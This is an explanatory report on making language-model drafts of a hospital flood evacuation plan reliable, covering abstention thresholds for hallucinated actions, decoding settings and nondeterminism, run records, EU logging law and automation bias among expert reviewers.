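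They define an action as hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time remaining to complete the task:

E[Tₜ₊₁ | a₀ … aₜ] ≥ E[Tₜ | a₀ … aₜ₋₁]

Here aₜ is the action, Tₜ is the time remaining before it, and Tₜ₊₁ is the time remaining after it, assuming all later actions are the best possible. Patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist is hallucinated because it leaves just as much to do. Shutting down an unrelated server is also hallucinated, since someone will have to start it again.

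A slow but necessary step passes this test. Suppose evacuating intensive care takes three hours, including 40 minutes to fetch portable oxygen. Once staff have the oxygen, two hours and 20 minutes remain, so fetching it was progress. The comparison has to use the time remaining because the total is three hours both before and after the step, which would make the step look useless. But the definition can also be too lenient. A step that takes an hour and saves ten minutes later reduces the time remaining, even though it delays the end of the evacuation by 50 minutes.

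Whether an action counts as hallucinated also depends on how completion is defined. Hammar and colleagues consider recovery complete when operators have contained the attack, assessed its scope, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, strengthened the system and restored its services. Copying a hard drive doesn't restore services, but it counts as progress because it preserves evidence. If a hospital defined a complete evacuation as an empty building, checking patients' identities would count as hallucinated, while moving a patient without the oxygen they need might not, because it could empty the building sooner. The hospital therefore needs a definition of completion that includes safety conditions, as well as strict rules against actions that are fast but harmful.

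### The consistency score

Nobody knows the true time remaining during an incident, so the system has the language model estimate it. The model proposes several actions and predicts how long the task would take to finish after each one. The system then calculates

consistency = exp(−β × variance of the predicted times)

where β sets how quickly the score falls as the predictions spread out. The score is 1 if all the predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they diverge. With β = 0.1, predictions of 10, 12 and 14 hours have a variance of 2.67 and score 0.77. Predictions of 5, 12 and 30 hours have a variance of about 111 and score almost zero. The value of β depends on the unit of time. If someone entered the first three predictions in minutes without changing β, they would also score almost zero.

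If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system picks the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains and either uses a digital twin to test the action it would have picked or asks an expert. It then adds the result to the prompt and has the model propose new actions. This continues until a set passes or a person stops the process.

The experiments used very strict settings. Hammar and colleagues counted time in actions instead of hours and set both β and the threshold to 0.9. With that β, predictions of 10, 10 and 11 actions score 0.82, so three whole-number predictions would pass only if they were identical. The paper's example of consistent predictions (10, 11 and 12 actions) scores 0.55, so the system would have abstained.

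The score compares predicted recovery times and ignores what the actions are. "Isolate the database server" and "Block the attacker's address" count as consistent if the model predicts the same recovery time for both. This avoids the problem that semantic entropy has when there are several good options. But three useless actions also score 1 if the model predicts the same time for each.

### How the threshold limits bad actions

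To choose the threshold, someone collects a calibration set of past cases in which the action the system would have picked was hallucinated. They calculate the consistency score of each case and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If there are n cases and the tolerated chance of accepting a bad action is κ, the threshold is the score in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − κ), rounded up

With 100 cases and a limit of 5%, k is 96, so the threshold is the 96th lowest score.

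The proof uses the rank of a new bad case's score among the n calibration scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, and all the cases are independent, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions. The case passes only if its score ranks above the threshold, which happens with probability 1 − k/(n + 1), and this is at most κ.

A limit of 5% needs at least 19 bad cases. With 19, the threshold is the highest score among them, and a new bad case has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher. With 18, k would still be 19, but there is no 19th score, so the system has to abstain every time. In general, a limit of κ needs at least 1/κ − 1 bad cases. A limit of 1% needs 99, and one as strict as the hospital's 0.033% for critical statements would need 2,999, which is more bad evacuation steps than most hospitals could collect.

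Hammar and colleagues point out that this proof works for any score. It would work even for a random score, but that score would also accept only about 5% of the good actions. The guarantee is therefore of little use unless the hospital also measures how many good actions pass.

### What the 5% refers to

The 5% is the chance that the system accepts an action if that action is hallucinated. The share of accepted actions that are hallucinated can be much higher.

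Suppose the system accepts 5% of bad actions and 60% of good ones. If 20 of every 100 proposals are bad, one bad action and 48 good ones pass, so about 2% of the accepted actions are bad. If 80 of every 100 are bad, four bad actions and 12 good ones pass, and 25% of the accepted actions are bad. The threshold has kept its promise in both cases. In general,

share of accepted actions that are bad = κb / (κb + g(1 − b))

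where b is the share of proposals that are bad, g is the share of good actions that pass, and κ is now the actual chance that a bad action passes. With a random score, g is also 5%, and the accepted actions are exactly as bad as the proposals.

The guarantee also covers only a single test, but the system keeps trying after it abstains. If the model proposed a bad action ten times in a row, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. Feedback should improve the later proposals, but it also makes them different from the calibration cases. A hospital should therefore limit the number of attempts and calibrate on whole sequences of attempts, because the plan uses the final result.

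### Results on 25 cyberattacks

Hammar and colleagues tested the system on 25 incidents from four public datasets, which included ransomware, attacks that overload a server, and multi-stage intrusions. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-14B, a small open model, for incident response. The model proposed three actions at a time, and they set the threshold using 100 bad cases. They compared the system with DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which are all much larger models.

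The system needed an average of 12.02 actions to recover from an attack. This was 26% fewer than the 16.21 needed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the larger models. The paper reports a reduction of up to 30%, which is roughly the gap to o3. Because the measure counts actions, a plan with fewer actions could still take longer in practice.

The experiments that removed individual parts of the system are more useful for judging the safeguards. Without abstention, the hallucination rate rose from 2% to 6%. Without either completion-time predictions or learning from feedback, recovery took 21 actions instead of 12. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. In a hospital, each request would require an expert's time or a simulator run.

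The comparison with the larger models probably overstates the benefit of the consistency test. The 2025 system used the same small model, also fine-tuned, and needed only 13.46 actions without ever abstaining. It proposed three actions, used the language model to simulate the rest of the recovery after each, and picked the action with the shortest predicted recovery. When Hammar and colleagues removed the fine-tuning from that system, it needed 25.68 actions, far more than any of the larger models. It needed 20.87 without the simulated recoveries and 14.68 without retrieved threat information. The drop from 13.46 to 12.02 actions is a better estimate of the benefit of abstention and feedback, though other details may also have changed.

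When the 2026 system abstained, it received a written explanation of why the action would or would not work, another advantage that the larger models apparently lacked. The experiments don't show how well the system would do with feedback from a digital twin that is sometimes wrong. Hammar and colleagues wrote the correct response plans themselves, based on descriptions of each attack and standard procedures. Security operators have not yet tried the system during a real incident.

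### Why proposing more actions is not enough

The 2025 paper tried to limit hallucinations by choosing among more candidate actions. If each candidate has a chance h of being hallucinated and the errors are independent, the chance that all N are hallucinated is hᴺ. For example, if h is 30%, three candidates would all be hallucinated 2.7% of the time.

This calculation may be unreliable because h has to be estimated and the candidates' errors may not be independent. Hammar and colleagues checked 30 actions, and at that sample size their formula adds about 28 percentage points to the observed rate for 99% confidence. An observed rate of 10% would become a limit of 38%, and three candidates would reduce it to about 5% if their errors are independent. If the model misinterprets the attack, all three may share the mistake, and the limit would stay near 38%.

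Even when one candidate is good, the system has to recognise it. The paper proves that it will do so if

δ > 2η × J × (J′ + 1)

where δ is the smallest reduction in recovery time that any good action makes, η measures how far the model's predictions of an action's effects differ from reality (from 0 to 2), and J and J′ are the longest expected recovery times in reality and according to the model. If both are 12 actions and every good action saves at least one, η has to be below about 0.003, so the predictions must be almost perfect. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so the method can work without it. But the measured hallucination rate fell roughly in a straight line as the number of candidates grew, much more slowly than the formula predicts. Hammar and colleagues took this as a sign that the conditions were not fully met, and advise that a person should check the actions before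 anyone carries them out in most cases.

### When the 2026 guarantee fails

The 2026 guarantee holds despite consistent errors if the calibration cases include enough of them, but these errors can make the system useless. If five or more of the 100 bad cases score exactly 1, the threshold is also 1, and the system always abstains because no action can score higher. If the calibration cases include too few consistent errors, the threshold will be too low, and more than 5% of bad actions may pass. The calibration cases should therefore cover every kind of bad action, including consistent errors.

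The assumption that future cases resemble past ones is harder to satisfy. Attackers change their methods, partly in response to the defences, and a new kind of attack may produce errors that score higher than any in the calibration set. The next flood may close a different road or arrive at night. The cases also have to be independent, and 19 bad steps from one drill are not, because they may all come from the same misunderstanding. A new model needs a new calibration set, since it will make different errors and predict different times. After an unusual event, staff should ignore the 5% figure and check every proposed action until they have enough new cases.

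Errors in a simulator also affect the feedback. Hammar and colleagues prove that the system will eventually find the best action, but the proof assumes that the feedback is right on average. A digital twin that always underestimates the time a lift needs violates this assumption, and each new round of feedback makes the model more likely to propose the lift. The feedback can also make the proposals more consistent, which may let a wrong action pass the threshold.

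The hospital can reduce this risk by checking the simulator against real measurements wherever that is safe. For example, staff can time a round trip in the east lift with two empty beds and a ventilator. If it takes 14 minutes instead of the simulated 12, moving even 12 patients would take 84 minutes, but the ramp floods after 80.

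## Recording prompts, model versions and decoding settings

The checks described so far apply to a single draft. When an error turns up, the hospital also has to find out where it came from and whether other plans contain it, which requires a run record of every generation. That record includes the decoding settings, which some people treat as a safeguard, though the evidence that a low temperature stops a model from making things up is poor.

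### What the settings do

Before a token is picked, the model gives each candidate a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T sets how strongly it favours the highest score. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which deals with hallucination in industry, gives the usual formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Intensive care is on the … floor", and its scores are 2 for "first", 1 for "second" and 0 for "third".

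| Temperature | "first" | "second" | "third" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

In the invented hospital, intensive care is on the second floor, but the model's most likely answer is the first floor. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of that wrong answer from 67% to 87% and roughly halves the chance of the right one. If intensive care were on the first floor, the same change would cut the error rate from 33% to 13%. *Toward Epistemic Stability* leaves the temperature at its default because a low setting makes output more repeatable but can't prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model.

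The record should also include top-p, the seed and the output limit. Top-p keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough to reach a total probability of p. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, the software would keep "first" and "second", which add up to 91%, and rescale them to 73% and 27%. The seed is the number that starts the random draw, so the same seed gives the same picks if the probabilities are also the same. The output limit is the largest number of tokens the model may produce. A plan that reaches the limit stops there, and the rest is missing.

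### Whether a lower temperature reduces hallucination

In the experiment most relevant to planners, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) put false information in the prompt. For *Multi-model assurance analysis*, they wrote 300 simulated patient cases, each with one invented test, sign or condition, and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. The six models did so in 66% of cases on average, and setting the temperature to zero did not significantly reduce the rate. A prompt designed to reduce hallucination lowered the average rate to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

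This result makes sense, because an invented detail in the prompt makes text that accepts it more likely. A planner who asks how to evacuate patients by the west lift in a building that doesn't have one could expect a similar result. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date, but a warning in the prompt takes almost no effort to add and is worth including.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a far larger test at the AI company Kamiwaza, with 35 open-weight models and temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Software generated the documents from a database, so every correct answer was known in advance. Some questions asked about things the documents did not contain, so any specific answer was a fabrication. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware,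 but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of them. Roig concludes that the advice to "just set temperature to zero" can increase hallucination for most models.

That conclusion is too strong, because it compares one setting with three. If temperature made no difference, zero would come out best about a quarter of the time, but it had the lowest fabrication rate in 47% of cases. Zero is therefore still a reasonable first guess for a model that nobody has tested. Temperature also had little effect on overall accuracy at the shortest document length, where a model's best and worst temperatures typically differed by about two percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70. Document length can also have a large effect. GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to 7% of the trap questions with 32,000 tokens of documents and to 70% with 200,000.

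At a temperature of zero, a model can also get stuck repeating itself on long documents, because it lacks the randomness that would help it break out of the loop. With 128,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of responses at zero and 2% at a temperature of 1.

Smaller experiments on temperature gave mixed results. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B described molecules less accurately as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents with an average of 2.48 detected errors at a temperature of 0 and 1.80 at 1, but the results varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. With a full set of safeguards, errors instead rose from 0.12 at 0 to 0.24 at 1.

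Neither a low nor a high temperature helps when a model is confidently wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) resampled such errors from two models ten times each. At temperatures up to 0.5, more than 82% of the new answers contained the same false name. At 0.7, about 70% did, and fewer than 7.1% gave the right name. At 1, the false name appeared less often, but the text became incoherent and no more accurate.

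Developers still list a low temperature as a safeguard against hallucination. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system that includes a temperature of 0.2 among its protections. The system also rejects any text containing a number it cannot trace to the prompt. This filter would stop an invented dose, but the low temperature would mostly make the system repeat the same invented dose across runs.

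### Why identical requests can give different answers

The same prompt can give different text even at a temperature of zero, where there is no random draw. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that repeating a prompt at zero produced different outputs about a quarter of the time with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time with llama3.1-8b.

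Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Rounding would not cause variation if the machine always added in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the order often depends on other people's requests. A provider processes many prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the software groups its additions. The hospital's prompt may share a batch with three others in the morning and thirty in the afternoon, and its scores will then differ slightly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning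 Buy?* (2026) explains that a tiny difference can change the chosen token when the top two scores are nearly equal. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the plan may change too.

Neither sending requests one at a time nor fixing the seed guarantees identical outputs. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone and found that outputs could differ depending on whether the server reused stored calculations from an earlier prompt. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested fixed seeds on thousands of responses from OpenAI's service and found a few points at which the texts diverged.

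A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers has more control. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* cites research in which local systems reproduced their output once the researchers had fixed the seed, batch size and decoding settings. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes specialised software that gives identical output even when batches change. Reproducible output helps staff investigate an error, because they can change one input and know that any difference came from it. However, a fully reproducible model can still repeat the same error every time, such as putting intensive care on the wrong floor.

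### Settings that current models no longer accept

Users of many recent models can't choose the temperature. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that the model ignores custom values for temperature and top-p. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models, gives the same warning for Claude Opus 4.7 and, in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, for Claude Sonnet 5. Moonshot AI's *Model Parameter Reference* lists both settings as fixed for Kimi K2.6. On OpenAI's forum, the thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 because GPT-5 mini supports only the default of 1. GPT-5.2 does accept a temperature when its reasoning is switched off, according to a table in another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*.

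A setting that a model ignores causes more trouble than one it rejects. The developer Schmalbach points out in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature* that the request still succeeds, so a program can lose a setting it relied on without anyone noticing. A hospital's record might then show a temperature of zero for text that the model generated at a different temperature. Google plans to make later models return an error instead, which will make the problem visible.

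Reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that the default effort is medium, whereas for Opus 5 it was high. A program that omits the setting will therefore run at a different effort after an upgrade from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, even if the rest of its request is the same. The record should include the effort value even when it is the default.

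The record should also name the model that answered, because Opus 5.5 sometimes declines a request for safety reasons, and developers can have the system retry automatically on another model. The hospital can't count on recording the model's reasoning, because Opus 5.5 returns that part empty by default. OpenAI lets developers attach up to 16 labels to a stored object, which is enough to link a response to a plan, a section and the person who asked for it. It has also supplied a system fingerprint, a code that helps users notice changes on OpenAI's side.

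### A complete run record

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool from Iowa State University in which a language model drafts an STPA analysis and ordinary software controls its structure. The researchers applied STPA to the tool itself, treating the model, the checking software and the engineer as parts of a system that could fail. The hazards they found included an unlogged model call, a model version that changes between runs, and a report emailed with errors still in it. They wrote eight rules to prevent such failures and linked each one to the code that enforces it.

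The tool writes two files. A manifest for the whole run records the tool's name and version, the exact version of its code, the system description, the model, temperature and seed, the list of principles given to the model, any starter material, and the full command that started the run. The tool also adds a line to a call log each time it calls the model, recording the time, the step of the analysis, the settings, the lengths of the prompt and response, how long the call took, and any error.

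The files contain hashes of the system description, the principles, the prompts and the responses. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Changing a single letter of the text gives a different code, so a reviewer can tell whether someone has altered a file since the run.

The hospital needs some fields that the tool's two files lack, mainly because several people will edit its plan, which depends on retrieved documents. The examples are invented.

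| Field | Example from the flood plan | In the STPA tool's files |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it, when, and for which part | Emergency planner, 4 December 2026, 14:10, intensive care section | Time and step |
| Model requested and model that answered | The exact identifier of each | Requested model |
| Decoding settings | Temperature and top-p "not adjustable", no seed, limit of 8,000 tokens | Temperature and seed |
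| Effort level | High | No |
| Prompt and standing instructions | Full text and hash | Hash, with full text of prompts as an option |
| Reference documents | Bed register of 1 December 2026, with every passage retrieved | Hash of the system description |
| Output | Full text, hash, and the reason the model stopped | Hash and length, with full text as an option |
| Software | Version of the drafting program and its search index | Version and full command |
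| Checks and edits | Verdict on each statement, who changed it and why | Reasons for overriding the checks |

The model's name is probably the most informative entry in the record. With the same instructions, seed and temperature, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions for three test systems and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183.

How each response ended must also be recorded. One model in the study, DeepSeek-V3, gave truncated answers for eight unsafe control actions, and the tool entered "not applicable" for them and noted the fault. An engineer who skipped the note could easily think the model had found no hazard.

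A manifest shows what the user requested, which may differ from what happened. Tetteh and colleagues report a temperature of zero for their runs with Claude Opus 4.8 through OpenRouter. OpenRouter says that Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature, so the setting probably had no effect on 4.8 either. They do warn that OpenRouter may ignore a seed or send a request to a different server, and they rely on the record to detect such changes.

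Records are also more likely to be complete if software rejects work without them. At Idaho National Laboratory, Bhave and colleagues require developers to state how much AI contributed to each AI-assisted change to their tritium program and to include a readable log of the session. Automatic checks look for this information on submission, and the project rejects any change that lacks it. The hospital could set its document system to reject any AI-assisted draft without a run record. Such a rule might have helped in the Chinese ship case, where officials discovered the use of AI only when they examined the report more closely.

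### A gate before distribution

The STPA tool also runs eight automatic checks before an analysis can leave the team. They look for faults such as vague wording, overconfident claims, missing links between hazards and constraints, and standards that don't appear on a reference list. If the checks find any errors, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email. The engineer can override the block by giving a written reason, which goes into the manifest. The tool always saves the working files, so the engineer can read and repair a faulty analysis.

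This is a sensible design, but the checks mostly test how constraints are written. They flag an "adequate" response time as unmeasurable, but would pass a response time of 200 milliseconds when the safe limit is 100. The override accepts any reason that isn't blank. The design also doesn't prevent an engineer from copying the working text into an email.

For the flood plan, the gate should depend on the hospital's own acceptance rules. It could block distribution until a named person has confirmed every critical statement and no contradictions remain. Staff must be able to override it, because the river may rise before the checks are complete. In that case, the copy that goes to the wards should list the unchecked statements on its first page, because a nurse about to use the lift won't see a reason stored in a manifest.

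### A result that disappeared on repetition

Tetteh and colleagues also report a result that did not hold up. They tested whether a longer list of principles in the prompt would make models mention more of the eight governance rules when analysing the tool. In an early run without deterministic settings, coverage rose with the length of the list and reached all eight rules only with the fullest one. When they repeated the experiment at a temperature of zero with a fixed seed, the pattern disappeared, and the models covered six rules with no list and three with the fullest.

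The second result was also unreliable, even though the settings were fixed. The researchers repeated the experiment with two more seeds, still at temperature zero. With no list, the number of unsafe control actions averaged 143, with a standard deviation of 26, and they now attribute most of the differences in the second experiment to noise. A seed should have no effect at temperature zero, so this variation presumably came from the way the providers ran the models.

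A hospital that compares two prompts or two models should run each of them several times and keep every record, including those that don't fit the overall result. If gpt-4o-mini gives different text a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed, a different answer on a single rerun after an error is weak evidence that the provider has altered the model.

### What reporting guidelines and the law require

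Medical researchers have guidelines for reporting prompts, model versions and settings. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, covers the model's name and version, the prompts, and settings such as the seed, temperature and output limit. MI-CLEAR-LLM, a shorter checklist from 2024, focuses on studies of accuracy. Its items include the exact wording of the prompts, the dates of the queries, and how the researchers dealt with randomness, including how many times they asked each question. Its 2025 update also covers how researchers accessed the model, such as through a chat window or a programming interface.

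Published studies often leave out details needed to repeat them. Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025) checked 159 medical studies from leading journals against the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist. Nearly all of them gave the model version, but only about half gave the exact prompts and about 15% clearly explained how they handled randomness.

Both guidelines are for research papers, so they don't require a hospital to record who approved a statement or which edition of a document the model used. Their questions about temperature also need a new answer, "not adjustable", for models on which the setting has no effect, because recording zero would be less accurate.

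The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and the organisations using these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, which include the triage of emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

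A general chatbot used to help draft an evacuation plan probably falls outside the high-risk category. Even where the law applies, six months is too short, because a flood may come years after the plan is written. The hospital should keep the record for as long as the plan is in force, and for some time afterwards in case of an investigation.

### Using the records, and what they cost

Staff can use a run record to answer questions about a draft, but the record doesn't catch errors by itself. Suppose a survey shows that the east ramp floods at 3.6 metres, but the draft gives 4.2. The record shows that the model took its figure from the first edition of the flood levels, which should no longer have been in the search index. Staff can then search the records for every other statement that used that edition, remove it from the index, and regenerate the affected sections. Without the record,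 they would have to reread every plan that mentions the ramp.

The record also helps staff find the cause of an error in a plan. It shows whether the search or the model failed, and staff can rerun the prompt several times to see how often the mistake recurs. If the model's output was correct but the plan is wrong, someone introduced the error while editing.

The hospital cannot rerun a prompt once the provider withdraws the model, so it should store every output. It should also save a set of test prompts and run them whenever the model, settings or search index changes.

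The records take little storage. If drafting and checking the plan takes 500 model calls of 10,000 tokens each, the text comes to about 20 megabytes. Reading all of it would take weeks, so staff will normally read only the few calls that produced a particular statement, and the fields have to be searchable so that they can find those calls.

Privacy is a more serious problem. The prompts may contain patients' details, staff telephone numbers and the building's weak points, and a complete log puts all of this in one place. For this reason, Tetteh and colleagues' tool stores only hashes of prompts and responses by default. That is safer, but an investigator with only a hash can't read the prompt that led to an error. The hash of a short text, such as a name, isn't fully private either, because someone could calculate the hashes of likely names and look for a match.

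The hospital can reduce the risk by keeping personal details out of the prompts. An evacuation plan has to account for the 16 patients in intensive care and how many of them are on ventilators, but it rarely needs their names. The hospital can then keep the full text in a store that only a few named people can open, and put the hashes and settings in an ordinary record that every reviewer can see.

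## What expert reviewers catch and miss

After the software checks the flood plan, people with the right expertise have to read and approve it. The hospital will rely on them to find what the software missed, but experts in several experiments missed more than half of a machine's errors. Some also gave up a correct judgement because the machine gave a different answer.

### The two errors of automation bias

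Automation bias, or following a machine's advice without checking it, leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a facilities manager who knows that the generator is in the basement leaves "on the roof" in the plan. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a reviewer reads only the 27 flagged statements and never notices that the plan leaves out the dialysis patients.

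People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

Researchers usually measure commission errors by recording an expert's own answer, showing the expert the machine's advice, and counting how often the expert switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. This method can't detect omission errors, so there is much less evidence about them.

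### Doctors who could see the model's sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied doctors whose AI adviser cited its sources, as the draft flood plan does. The researchers' system, CORA, answers questions by searching dermatology guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

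The physician first answered each question alone. CORA's answer then appeared with the passages it cited, and the physician judged whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer. The physician then kept or changed their original answer. Nobody told the physicians which of CORA's answers were wrong, and the instructions forbade them to look anything up.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

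| Answer without CORA | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

The physicians had no second attempt without CORA, so some of the gain could have come from thinking again. The published counts suggest that little of it did, because no physician went on to find the right answer in the 44 cases where both the physician and CORA were wrong.

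Average accuracy doesn't show how the physicians dealt with CORA's mistakes, so Chanda and colleagues used two other measures:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to CORA's right answer / all cases where the physician was wrong and CORA was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / all cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong

Ideally, both would be 100%. Someone who always deferred to CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians scored 64.3% (110 of 171) and 64.6% (31 of 48), so they were using some judgement about when to follow the advice. That judgement seems to have depended largely on the citations.

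| Measure | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Relative self-reliance | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians almost always kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong and its citations looked irrelevant, but they gave it up in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the wrong answer.

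Physicians had good reason to trust answers with supporting citations. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians who rated them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% otherwise. But a cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

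These results come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals for relative self-reliance are 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. The physicians also decided which citations counted as support after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted the original answer may have been more likely both to see support and to switch. Researchers would have to attach good and bad citations at random to find out whether the citations caused the switching.

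CORA's mistakes still made physicians less accurate. The counts imply that it was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians had the right answer in 48 of these (52%) before they saw its advice and in 31 (34%) afterwards.

### Doctors who edited drafts

Editing a draft resembles reviewing a plan more than answering exam questions does. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and asked them to edit the replies before sending them. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

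The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports a test of 20 doctors on four AI-generated drafts that contained errors. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of these drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits, and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. With only four errors, the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose, but none of the four was obscure to a practising doctor.

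Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors caught harmful omissions about as often as factual errors. The language models they tested were much worse at detecting omissions. The researchers took clinical notes that they had checked against consultation transcripts, removed a fact from each, and had the models score both versions. The models gave the incomplete note the lower score in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers added or altered content instead, the models gave the changed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs. A reviewer who relies on such a checker to find missing items will rarely be alerted to them, which leads to omission errors.

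### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all had 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The first group's recommendations had no errors, while the researchers had put errors into three of the second group's six. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three faulty cases, the loss on those was about 28 points.

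About 70% of the trial's participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were much less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

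In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used natural errors instead of planted ones. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a particular genetic test. Experts followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (about 7%), and from a wrong answer to a right one in 29.

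The estimates came closer to the truth on average, even though following the AI across the 25% line did slightly more harm than good. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among those where it was wrong. On the other hand, nobody repeated the task without the AI, and some experts would probably have changed their estimates after two weeks anyway.

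The largest effect comes from an earlier experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures trust in a supposed AI rather than the effect of a real one.

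### Cadets, engineers and intelligence analysts

There is little evidence from outside medicine. Kahn and colleagues had 236 US military cadets at West Point identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from three features, within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. These percentages include trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, as estimated by the study's statistical model.

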